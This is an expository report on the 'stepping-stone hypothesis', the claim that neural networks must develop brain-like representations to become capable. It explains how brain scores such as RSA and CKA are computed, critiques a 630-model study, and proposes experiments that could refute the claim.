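# Are brain-like representations necessary or sufficient for advanced AI capabilities? Testing the stepping-stone hypothesis

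## How neural networks are compared with brains

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple computing units. For more than a decade, neuroscientists have compared the activity of these units with recordings from the brains of people and monkeys, using the same pictures or sentences for both. The two often resemble each other far more than expected by chance, and for years the networks best at recognising objects or predicting words also tended to resemble the brain most. Many researchers call this brain-likeness "brain alignment", a term unrelated to human values. A study of some 630 models, first posted in 2025, proposed the stepping-stone hypothesis, which holds that a network must pass through brain-like representations to reach high capability, meaning high measured performance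 on tasks.

The stepping-stone hypothesis would matter outside neuroscience if it were true. People who inspect an AI system need to find which of its internal patterns correspond to the concepts they care about, and a system could in principle sort the world in ways that have no human counterpart. If capable systems had to be brain-like, their concepts might be easier to map onto ours, but if brain-likeness only accompanies some kinds of learning, a system's capability is no reason to expect this. Even if capable systems did have to be brain-like, the inference would be weak, because the usual measures capture broad similarity over many inputs and a high value does not locate any particular concept.

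### What a representation is, and how researchers record one

A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network or a brain encodes an input. In a network, it is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a given layer, so a photograph of a dog produces 1,000 numbers in a layer of 1,000 units. Language models produce one such list for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the experimenter either picks one list, often the last, or averages them. Repeating this for *n* inputs gives a matrix *X* with one row per input and one column per unit. The numbers are exact, and anyone with the model can reproduce them.

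Brain recordings form a second matrix, *Y*, with the same *n* rows and one column per channel. The type of channel depends on the recording instrument.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tracks blood oxygen in each. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains that this signal is an indirect measure of neural activity and trails it by a few seconds. fMRI can cover the whole brain, but its resolution is coarse. A voxel of about one cubic millimetre contains one to two million neurons and other cells, according to *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight adults each looked at roughly 10,000 photographs, in most cases three times, while a powerful scanner imaged their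 brains every 1.6 seconds in 1.8-millimetre voxels.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast, but each electrode mixes signals from a wide area. *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines* uses data from ten people who each wore 64 electrodes, sampled 1,000 times a second, while they viewed images for 100 milliseconds each. The analysis used 200 images, each shown 80 times, and the networks received the same images, shrunk to their input size.

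The cleanest recordings come from electrodes inside the visual cortex of monkeys, where each electrode registers the firing of a few nearby neurons. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* uses recordings from 15 electrode arrays in two macaques. The arrays were in three areas along the visual pathway, with V1 near its start, V4 in the middle, and inferotemporal cortex (IT) at its end, where neural activity distinguishes objects regardless of their position or angle. The monkeys viewed more than 20,000 natural images, 100 of them 30 times each.

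Studies of language usually compare models with the language network, a set of frontal and temporal brain regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond much more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Researchers use this difference in response to locate the network in each participant, then record its activity while the participant reads or listens.

### Three brain scores

The rows of *X* and *Y* match because the inputs are the same, but the columns do not, since no particular voxel is the counterpart of unit 17. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presented this mismatch as the central difficulty in testing models against brain data. Every brain score, meaning any number that measures brain-likeness, needs a way to handle it.

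**Linear predictivity** learns a translation from units to channels. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, describe the standard recipe. On one part of the inputs, the researcher fits a ridge regression, which expresses each channel as a weighted sum of units while penalising large weights:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \lVert Y_{\text{train}}-X_{\text{train}}W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

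Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the double bars with subscript *F* denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The researcher then applies the weights to inputs held out from the fit and correlates prediction with recording, channel by channel:

$$r_j=\operatorname{corr}\left(X_{\text{test}}\,\hat w_j,\; y_{j,\text{test}}\right)$$

The score is the mean or median of these correlations, usually over several splits of the data. Holding inputs out is essential because a regression with more weights than data points can reproduce its training data perfectly, including the noise. For example, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) used brain responses to 384 sentences in one experiment, while a single layer of GPT2-xl, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has 1,600 units.

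Regression can amplify a weak signal in the network as easily as it can use a strong one. Even a good fit therefore means only that the information can be extracted from the network's activity, which it may not dominate.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** avoids the translation altogether by comparing pairs of inputs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, lay out the steps. First compute, within the network, how different the activity patterns for every two inputs are, commonly as one minus their correlation:

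$$D_{ij}=1-\operatorname{corr}(x_i,x_j)$$

The same comparisons within the brain region produce a second *n* by *n* dissimilarity matrix, which has the same shape as the model's regardless of how many units or voxels went into each. The score is the correlation between the two matrices' entries, counting each pair once. Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks instead of raw values, because brain dissimilarities may not increase linearly with the model's.

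A made-up case with four inputs shows the whole calculation.

| Input | Network (4 units) | Brain region (5 voxels) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Cat | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 |
| Car | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| Truck | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 |

Take dog and cat in the network. Subtracting the mean of 2.5 leaves (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5, 0.5, 1.5). Multiplying these position by position and adding up gives 4, and the squares within each pattern add up to 5, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8 and the dissimilarity is 0.2. The same arithmetic for every pair, in the order dog, cat, car, truck, fills both matrices:

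$$D^{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2&2.0&1.4\\0.2&0&1.8&1.0\\2.0&1.8&0&0.6\\1.4&1.0&0.6&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad D^{\text{brain}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2&1.8&1.9\\0.2&0&1.3&1.6\\1.8&1.3&0&0.1\\1.9&1.6&0.1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Six pairs lie above the diagonal: dog–cat, dog–car, dog–truck, cat–car, cat–truck and car–truck. From least to most dissimilar, their ranks are 1, 6, 4, 5, 3, 2 in the network and 2, 5, 6, 3, 4, 1 in the brain. The squared rank differences sum to 12, and Spearman's formula for six items gives

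$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 12}{6\,(6^2-1)}\approx 0.66$$

Both systems separate animals from vehicles, but they differ on finer distinctions, such as whether a dog is further from a car or from a truck.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** also compares relations between inputs, but it works with dot products and keeps their size. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare one network with another. The researcher first subtracts each column's mean from *X* and *Y*. The linear version is then

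$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the network's dot product for that pair times the brain's. The denominator rescales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1. More general versions replace the dot product with another similarity function *k*, collect the values in matrices *K* and *L*, and use

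$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},\qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

where *H* is the matrix that does the centring and tr is the sum of the diagonal. HSIC stands for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear version and a common nonlinear one gave similar results in most of their experiments.

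Rotating all the activity patterns together or multiplying them by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because, in networks trained from different random starting points, activity ends up varying most along similar directions. A measure that ignores the amount of variation along each direction would not detect this similarity.

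For the four inputs above, linear CKA is 0.93 and RSA is 0.66. The scores differ because both systems share the large contrast between animals and vehicles, which dominates CKA's dot products, whereas RSA's ranks give the small disagreements equal weight. A brain score therefore means little without knowing the metric. The metrics also aren't equally trustworthy. On current language recordings, CKA failed a basic check that AlKhamissi and colleagues ran.

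### The noise ceiling

Recordings of the brain's response to the same stimulus differ from one presentation to the next. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* lists breathing, shifts of attention and measurement error among the reasons. Even a perfect model of a brain region would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the recordings. The best score that the noise allows is called the noise ceiling.

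Researchers estimate the noise ceiling from the data. With many repeats of each input, they can measure how much a channel's response varies across repeats. When repeats are scarce, as in most language experiments, they predict one person's brain activity from other people's. Schrimpf and colleagues did this with groups of increasing size and extrapolated to an infinitely large group. For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. They get the upper bound by correlating each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average over everyone, which overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own noise. They get the lower bound by leaving that person out of the average, which underestimates it.

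Many studies then divide a model's raw correlation by the ceiling. If the raw correlation is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, the normalized score is 0.5, which means the model achieves half the highest correlation any model could reach.

Dividing scores by the noise ceiling makes datasets comparable, but it can make a model's fit look better than it is. The three ceilings in Schrimpf and colleagues were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, so a model that reaches "100 per cent" on the first has a raw correlation of about 0.32 with the recordings. Any error in such a small ceiling also shifts every score divided by it. Monkey recordings have higher ceilings, and the same paper cites one of 0.82 for IT.

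### How the link between performance and brain-likeness came to light

The link first appeared clearly in vision. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images. The images showed animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables at varying sizes and angles, against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers averaged the firing at each site from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared. They then ran the same images through thousands of candidate networks and measured how well a simple classifier could name the object category from each network's output, and how well a regression from that output predicted the responses at the IT sites.

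Among 2,016 networks with randomly drawn designs, the two measures correlated at 0.55. Among 2,043 that an automated search had optimised for categorisation, without any brain data, the correlation rose to 0.78. The team went on to build a larger network that matched human accuracy on the task, and it predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the best earlier model. (Explained variance is a squared correlation, so this corresponds to a normalized correlation of about 0.7.)

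In the same paper, an imaginary observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels predicted IT less well than the network did, so accuracy alone does not produce a brain-like system; the layered architecture also contributed. The best categorisers predicted IT as well as networks chosen directly for predicting IT, but choosing networks that way did not yield the best categorisers.

Schrimpf and colleagues applied the approach to language, using 43 models that ranged from simple tables of word meanings to transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. The brain data came from three small groups: ten people who read short passages in an fMRI scanner, five who read sentences word by word with electrodes on or in the brain, and five who listened to five-minute stories during fMRI. They fitted regressions on 80 per cent of the inputs, tested them on the remaining 20 per cent, and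 reported the results for each model's best layer.

Models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 across models. GPT2-xl had the highest scores. It reached nearly the full ceiling on the two reading datasets and 32 per cent of the ceiling on the stories, where the raw correlation was only about 0.06. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not track brain scores. The link therefore depended on which capability was measured, and even for next-word prediction, a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between models. Some of the brain-likeness did not come from learning, since GPT2-xl with random weights still averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling.

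In vision, the trend has since reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that brain scores fall as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification, rises beyond about 70 per cent.

Both founding studies mostly compared finished networks, which cannot show whether brain-likeness comes before capability or whether capability depends on it. To study which comes first, researchers use checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 34 checkpoints for each of eight language models in the Pythia family, from the untrained state to about 300 billion tokens of text. At each checkpoint they computed brain scores and ran benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. One benchmark, BLiMP, tests a model's grasp of English grammar with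 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Testing whether capability depends on brain-likeness calls for ablation, which means switching off part of a network and measuring the loss in performance.

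## The study that proposed the stepping stone

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 630 trained networks with one set of brain recordings and also followed ten networks through training. They framed the work as a test of convergent evolution. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes, and brains and networks might likewise arrive at similar solutions because they face similar problems. The team based the stepping-stone hypothesis on the training runs. They presented a revised version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, with new statistics and a more cautious claim.

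### Photographs for the people, captions for the language models

The collection had 594 vision models and 36 language models. Of the vision models, 243 were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, 205 were transformers, and 146 combined the two designs. The largest had about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The language models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

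The brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Shen and colleagues used data from the four of its eight participants who had complete recordings. For each person, the main analyses covered 24,980 responses to photographs that none of the others saw.

The vision models received the same photographs. The language models instead received captions, such as "A giraffe stands on a path surrounded by lush green vegetation", inside a prompt that asked the model to consider the image. The researchers recorded each layer's activity at the last token. In the Llama version of the prompt, that token is part of the marker that opens the model's reply, so the model has processed the whole caption by that point.

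The people in the scanner saw photographs but did not read the captions, so a language model's brain score compares the model's response to a sentence with a person's response to a photograph of the scene. A model can score well by encoding what the scene contains (a giraffe, outdoors, greenery), and its command of grammar or argument hardly affects the score. Schrimpf and colleagues, by contrast, gave people and models the same text.

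The brain score was CKA with a radial kernel, a similarity function that depends only on the distance between two activity patterns. In its usual form it is

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ is the kernel's width. With σ = 1, two patterns at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61 and two at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.01, so only close neighbours count. With σ = 3, the values are 0.95 and 0.61, and the comparison takes in broader groupings of the inputs.

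Shen and colleagues divided the cortex into 180 regions and each model's layers into eight segments by depth. They then computed CKA across models, layers, regions, people and kernel widths, which produced more than 60 million values. The total is that large because they divided the data so finely, and the correlation for language models still has 36 data points.

To compare brain similarity with performance, the researchers scored each model by its average similarity to the best-matching 5 per cent of brain regions (nine of the 180), measured at three quarters of the model's depth. The score therefore reflects only the strongest matches, which need not be in the visual cortex. Vision models resembled visual regions most, and the resemblance increased in their later layers. Language models most resembled the default mode network, a set of regions that the researchers associate with abstract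 meaning, and limbic regions, which include parts of the temporal lobe and the underside of the frontal lobe.

The choice of kernel width affected this map. As Shen and colleagues widened the kernel, early visual areas such as V1 scored lower relative to other regions, and the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, scored higher. They interpret the shift as a gradient from areas that encode specific features to areas that combine information. That may be right, but the brain region a model most resembles still depends partly on kernel width. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that CKA also overestimates brain-likeness on language recordings.

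### Better models had higher brain scores

For language models, Shen and colleagues used scores from LLM Leaderboard 2, a public ranking that combines six benchmarks. The models' overall scores correlated with their brain scores at 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 0.94). For vision models, ImageNet accuracy correlated with brain score at 0.53 (interval 0.47 to 0.59). Brain-likeness thus accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in performance among the language models and 28 per cent among the vision models.

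| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Leaderboard 2 | Combination of the next six | 0.89 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 0.84 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.83 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.77 |
| MATH, level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.76 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.66 |
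| Chatbot Arena | People's preferences between chatbots | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Classifying photographs | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that mislead classifiers | 0.46 |

The correlations for language are surprisingly high, because a brain's response to a photograph has no obvious connection with competition mathematics. Shen and colleagues suggest that demanding tasks push networks harder towards brain-like solutions. A simpler explanation is that these benchmarks largely rank the models in the same order, so anything that tracks general quality will correlate with all of them. Many of the models are also closely related. Fourteen of the 36 belong to the Qwen family and eight to Gemma, which leaves fewer independent observations than assumed in calculating the very small p-values.

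In both groups a logarithmic curve fitted slightly better than a straight line. The language curve is

$$\text{performance}=73.43+19.06\,\ln(\text{brain score})$$

which gives about 16 points on the leaderboard at a brain score of 0.05, 30 at 0.10 and 43 at 0.20. Each further 13 points therefore goes with a doubling of the brain score. Shen and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, in which brain-likeness grows more slowly as performance improves, but the curve has the opposite shape. Their other remark fits it better: brain scores keep rising as models approach the top of a benchmark.

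The vision result conflicts with the decline that Linsley and colleagues found above about 70 per cent accuracy. Shen and colleagues plotted models with accuracies from roughly 60 to 90 per cent, and the overall trend is still upwards. At least one of the two trends must depend on how the researchers measured brain-likeness or chose their models.

Larger models usually perform better, so size alone could produce a correlation between brain-likeness and performance. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, their slides for the 2026 conference, Shen, Zhao and colleagues report correlations of 0.54 for language and 0.31 for vision after controlling for size. Squaring these figures shows that brain-likeness accounts for 29 per cent of the variation in performance that size leaves unexplained for language, and about 10 per cent for vision. The researchers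 conclude that capability, not parameter count, tracks brain-likeness. Their results support a weaker claim, because the fall in the language correlation from 0.89 to 0.54 implies that size was responsible for a good part of the original link. Better models also have more in common than size, and a partial correlation cannot remove a cause that nobody measured.

Two pairs of models control for size more directly. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, which other developers made by training Llama-3.1-8B further, had a higher brain score and performed better than the original. The SimPO variant of Google's gemma-2-9b scored lower than the standard version on both measures. In both pairs, the more brain-like model performed better, though two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

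The results hardly varied between the four participants. Correlations between pairs of participants ranged from 0.997 to 1.000 for language models and from 0.970 to 0.999 for vision models. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of universal principles of computation. The agreement shows that the ranking of models does not depend on one person's noisy recordings, but a bias in the metric would affect all four people's results and produce the same agreement.

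Two further results from the slides are harder to interpret. The best language models reach the noise ceiling in 88 per cent of brain regions, but the highest brain scores in the main comparison are only slightly above 0.2, so those ceilings are presumably low. In a Mantel test, which correlates two tables of distances, models with similar profiles across brain regions and layers were no more likely than others to have similar benchmark results. The overall level of brain-likeness correlated with performance, but its pattern varied mostly with the type of architecture.

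### Brain scores rose early in training

Shen and colleagues used training checkpoints to find out whether brain-likeness or performance came first. For language, they tested six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, and PIQA tests common sense about the physical world. For vision, they trained four sizes of the MixNet image classifier and tracked accuracy on ImageNet.

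The researchers considered two possibilities. The first is that training for the task leads a network to brain-like representations. This is close to what this report calls the by-product hypothesis, in which the representations result from learning but don't help the network perform the task. The second is that the network needs brain-like representations before it can perform well. They expected to tell the two apart by the order in which brain-like representations and good performance appeared.

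In the MixNet models, the brain score reached about 85 per cent of its maximum by 20 per cent of training. Accuracy began to improve only after about 5 per cent of training and climbed more gradually. The gap between brain score and performance was wider in language. Pythia's brain scores started rising at about 1 per cent of training and were stable by about 10 per cent, or about 30 billion tokens, when performance on LAMBADA and PIQA had reached only about half of its maximum.

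These percentages are hard to compare because the curves start at different levels. An untrained network already has some brain score, while its accuracy on ImageNet is close to zero. The marks on the MixNet plots run from 0.016 to 0.040. If a brain score rose across exactly that range, it would start at 40 per cent of its maximum, and when it reached 85 per cent, it would have made 75 per cent of its gain. On PIQA, it is the task accuracy that starts high, since guessing gets half the answers right. The best Pythia models get roughly 70 per cent, so "half of the maximum" makes sense only if measured from the guessing level. A fair comparison would measure every curve from its own starting level.

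Within each MixNet run, brain score and accuracy also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 across checkpoints, so the network is unlikely to have been brain-like but bad at its task for long. The correlations in the Pythia runs were lower, between 0.73 and 0.95, so the case that brain score rose before accuracy is stronger there. But those runs have few data points. For one of the models, the researchers report a correlation of 0.75 with a p-value of 0.008, which corresponds to 11 checkpoints.

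The single brain score also hides what individual layers were doing. In the Pythia models:

- The earliest layers stayed low and flat throughout. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the brain data, which contain responses to pictures and offer little for word-level processing to match.
- Layers from about half to three quarters of the way through rose during the first 10 per cent of training and then declined moderately.
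- The last layers started later and were still rising after the middle layers had begun to fall.

The differences were sharper in the three largest models. Performance kept improving as the middle layers became less brain-like, so later gains did not require those layers to stay as brain-like as they had been. This is compatible with the hypothesis, since a stepping stone can be left behind. The late rise in the last layers fits the hypothesis less well, because a researcher who scored only those layers would find a smaller lead, or possibly none.

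It is also unclear how far the result extends. The marks for brain score on the Pythia plots stop at 0.045, near the bottom of the range for the 36 finished language models, and none of the Pythia models studied has more than 2.8 billion parameters. The claim about "higher capabilities" therefore rests on small models learning fairly basic tasks. The study did not follow any model through training to the level of the best models on the leaderboard.

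For the 2026 version, the team added Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of another series made from its own past values. Past brain-likeness helped to forecast performance in 9 of 10 cases, and past performance helped to forecast brain-likeness in 3 of 10. The total of ten matches the six Pythia and four MixNet runs. If both counts refer to the same ten cases, each measure helped to forecast the other in at least two of them.

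The asymmetry is the study's best evidence for a lead, because it does not depend on choosing a threshold such as 85 per cent. However, Shen and colleagues' slides omit details needed to judge how strong that evidence is: how many checkpoints back each forecast reached, which benchmark and layers supplied the two series, and whether they corrected for running 20 tests. With series as short as 11 points, any of these choices could change the counts. A Granger test also detects only whether one series helps to forecast another, so a third process that affects brain-likeness first and performance later would also produce a positive result.

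### The claim became weaker in 2026

The abstract of the 2025 version states that developing brain-like representations "may be a necessary stepping stone toward higher capabilities". Elsewhere, the paper somewhat less cautiously calls these representations stepping stones "rather than mere by-products of optimization". Yet the abstract also concludes that training for task performance naturally drives AI systems towards brain-like strategies, which is the first of the two possibilities the researchers had contrasted. Both could be true at different stages of training, but the paper does not explain how.

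The team's parallel preprint, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, states that brain-like representations constitute "a fundamental stepping stone toward enhanced capabilities". This version of the claim omits both "necessary" and "may be".

The ICML abstract of *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2026) no longer mentions a stepping stone. It states that past brain-likeness predicts future performance "more reliably than the reverse" and describes brain-like representations as "a robust early-emerging correlate of learning". If a property is necessary for a capability, no model can gain the capability without it, and preventing the property should prevent the capability. Neither follows if the property is only a correlate that emerges early, which is all that a study without any intervention could establish. The slides for the same conference still suggest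 a causal role, stating that brain-like structure "scaffolds later task gains".

Shen and colleagues (2025) acknowledged three limits of their study. Functional MRI is slow, so it may miss fast changes in brain activity. Large models may have seen benchmark questions in their training text, which would inflate their scores. And the participants only looked at pictures, which restricts what the data can show about language or abstract reasoning.

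By 2026 the caveat about pictures had moved from the end of the paper to the abstract, which now states that the language results "reflect visual-semantic alignment". It applies to the timing as much as to the correlations. Telling a caption about a giraffe from one about a kitchen is probably among the easier things a language model learns, while LAMBADA requires using the context of a whole passage. Pythia's brain scores may have levelled off first simply because they measured the easier skill.

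## Turning the claim into predictions that could fail

"Stepping stone" covers several claims, and an observation that refutes one may not refute the others. Shen and colleagues set out to test the claim that a network must become brain-like before it can perform well. Even that claim doesn't specify whether the network has to stay brain-like, whether being brain-like is enough, or whether a network that skipped the step would fail or just learn more slowly.

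### Four claims and what would refute them

Before seeing any results, researchers should choose two thresholds for each claim: the level of performance that counts as capable and the brain score that counts as brain-like.

| Claim | Meaning | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary at the end | Every capable finished model is brain-like | One capable finished model that is not brain-like |
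| Necessary on the way | Every capable model was brain-like at some point before it became capable | One training run that reaches capability without having been brain-like |
| Sufficient | Every brain-like model is capable | One brain-like model that is not capable |
| Speeds learning | A model that becomes brain-like early needs less training to become capable | A matched comparison in which early brain-likeness saves no training |

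"Necessary on the way" is the stepping-stone hypothesis in the strict sense. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tracked another kind of human-likeness during training: how much a language model's word probabilities help to predict how long people spend reading each word. In Pythia models, the fit peaks after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of training, then levels off or declines even as the models keep getting better at predicting text. Examining only the finished models would miss this peak. The study used reading times, not brain recordings, but a brain score that followed the same course would refute "necessary at the end" without refuting "necessary on the way".

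A useful threshold for brain-likeness has to lie above the scores of untrained networks. Half the noise ceiling is too low, because the untrained GPT2-xl that Schrimpf and colleagues tested reached it on average. With that threshold, sufficiency fails immediately, since a network can count as brain-like before it has learned anything. The claim that networks must become brain-like on the way to advanced capabilities also holds trivially for any network that starts above the threshold.

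"Necessary" has a logical sense and a causal one. In logic, "brain-likeness is necessary for capability" is equivalent to "capability guarantees brain-likeness". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that when X is a necessary cause of Y, Y need not be a sufficient cause of X. For example, oxygen is a necessary cause of fire, but fire does not produce oxygen.

If the by-product hypothesis is right, brain-likeness could be logically necessary for capability without being causally necessary. Learning a task might always make a network brain-like as a side effect, in which case every capable model would be brain-like even though brain-likeness contributes nothing. The stepping-stone hypothesis requires causal necessity, meaning that stopping a network from becoming brain-like would also stop it from becoming capable.

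### Any capable system, or networks trained on human data

The hypothesis also needs a scope. A single capable system that never became brain-like would refute the claim that brain-like representations are necessary for any capable system. The claim is much narrower if it covers only networks trained on human data. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and they chose what to photograph and how to label it. A network that learns to reproduce these choices may pick up human ways of categorizing the world from the data, whether or not the task requires them.

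Nearly all the evidence concerns networks of this kind, so it can refute the general claim but can't do much to support it. A fair test would need capable systems that learned from something else, such as raw sensor readings or games played against themselves. Even then, a brain score requires inputs that both the system and a person can process, so there is no obvious brain recording to compare with a model trained on protein sequences.

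### Four explanations for one correlation

At least four causal structures could lie behind the finding that better models have higher brain scores and that the scores rise early.

One possibility is that brain-likeness causes capability, because the network builds brain-like representations and then uses them to do the task. A second is that learning to do the task makes the network brain-like. A third is that a common cause raises both. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) lists three candidates: the statistics of natural images, the structure of the task, and built-in features of the architecture. A fourth possibility is that the early lead is an artefact of measurement, for instance because the brain score levels off once a network has learned something easy. In that case, one of the first three explanations may still account for the correlation between brain-likeness and capability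 across finished models.

The table lists the predictions of each explanation. The column for brain-likeness as a cause assumes the strict version, in which a network can't become capable without it. If brain-likeness only helped, removing it would delay capabilities or reduce them by less.

| Test | Brain-likeness causes capability | Capability causes brain-likeness | A third factor causes both | The lead is an artefact |
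|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in training | Brain-likeness first in every run | Together, or capability first | Either, depending on which responds sooner to the factor | Changes with the brain score, benchmark or threshold |
| "Capable but not brain-like" corner of the scatter plot | Empty, unless models lose brain-likeness later | Empty if learning always has this side effect | Sparse, but models can fall there | No prediction of its own |
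| Early removal | Capability does not appear | Capability appears anyway | Capability appears, unless removal also damages the factor | Same result as a control |
| Late removal | Loss only if the model still relies on brain-likeness | No loss | No loss, unless removal also damages the factor | Same result as a control |
| Early addition | Earlier capability, if nothing else is missing | No gain | No gain, unless addition also strengthens the factor | Same result as a control |
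| Correlation after controlling for the third factor | Remains | Remains | Disappears if the researchers measured the factor well | No prediction of its own |

A strong correlation is compatible with every column. It need not even mean that brain-likeness improves performance steadily. ERIM's *Chapter 6 NCA's statistics*, from the management research institute at Erasmus University Rotterdam, uses a simulation to demonstrate that a necessary condition can produce a correlation by itself. A simple case shows how large it can be. Suppose models' brain scores *B* are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each score only sets an upper limit on capability *C*, which falls with equal probability anywhere between 0 and *B*. Then

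$$\operatorname{corr}(B,C)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(B,C)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(B)\operatorname{var}(C)}}=\frac{1/24}{\sqrt{(1/12)(7/144)}}\approx 0.65$$

This is higher than the 0.53 that Shen and colleagues found for vision models.

A common cause can produce an even stronger correlation, and one that survives an attempt to control for it. Suppose brain-likeness and capability each correlate at 0.95 with the richness of a network's features and have no other connection. They will then correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. Researchers can't observe richness directly, so they control for a stand-in, such as model size, that correlates with it at 0.8. The stand-in then correlates with each measure at 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the partial correlation is

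$$\frac{0.9025-0.76^2}{1-0.76^2}\approx 0.77$$

Most of the correlation remains, even though brain-likeness has no effect in this example. A correlation that disappears under such a control is therefore more informative than one that persists.

The scatter plot tests necessity better than the correlation does. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How does NCA work?* describes Necessary Condition Analysis, which plots the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, then looks for an empty space in the upper left. If brain score is the condition, capable models that aren't brain-like would appear in that corner. The method also draws a "ceiling line" along the edge of the empty space, so the required brain score can rise with capability.

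A convincing counterexample in that corner refutes "necessary at the end", but an empty corner is less conclusive. It may be empty because learning always makes networks brain-like, or because nobody has built the kind of model that would fill it. *Chapter 4 Data analysis*, a guide to the same method, therefore also considers the rest of the plot. Many cases where the condition and the outcome are both low support necessity, as do many where both are high. A plot with only a few models of low brain-likeness would provide little evidence about what such models can do.

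### Removal from a finished model tests present reliance

The most direct way to test for causation seems to be to remove a capable model's brain-likeness and see what it can no longer do. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), for example, compares versions of the language model BERT that fit brain recordings poorly with versions that keep their fit. Such comparisons can show whether a model relies on brain-likeness now, but not whether it needed brain-likeness to become capable.

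A network can need brain-like representations to learn a capability but not to perform it afterward, or the reverse. For example, it might use them early in training to develop better representations, then stop relying on them. Removing them from the trained network would then cause no loss in performance, even though the network could not have learned without them.

Removing representations can also hurt performance when they were never needed. A feature may lose its function but remain so entangled with the rest of the network that the network can't recover from its removal, a possibility that *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares to the human tailbone. Removal may also produce patterns of activity that never occurred in training, in which case almost any comparable disturbance would do harm.

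### The early-block test

The strongest test of the stepping-stone hypothesis is to intervene during training. Researchers would first train a network normally and note when its brain score rises. They would then train a second copy on the same data, with a penalty that keeps its brain score low during that period. After that, they would remove the penalty and continue training until both networks had used the same amount of computation. A permanent penalty could interfere with learning the task throughout training, so a poor final result might reflect that interference.

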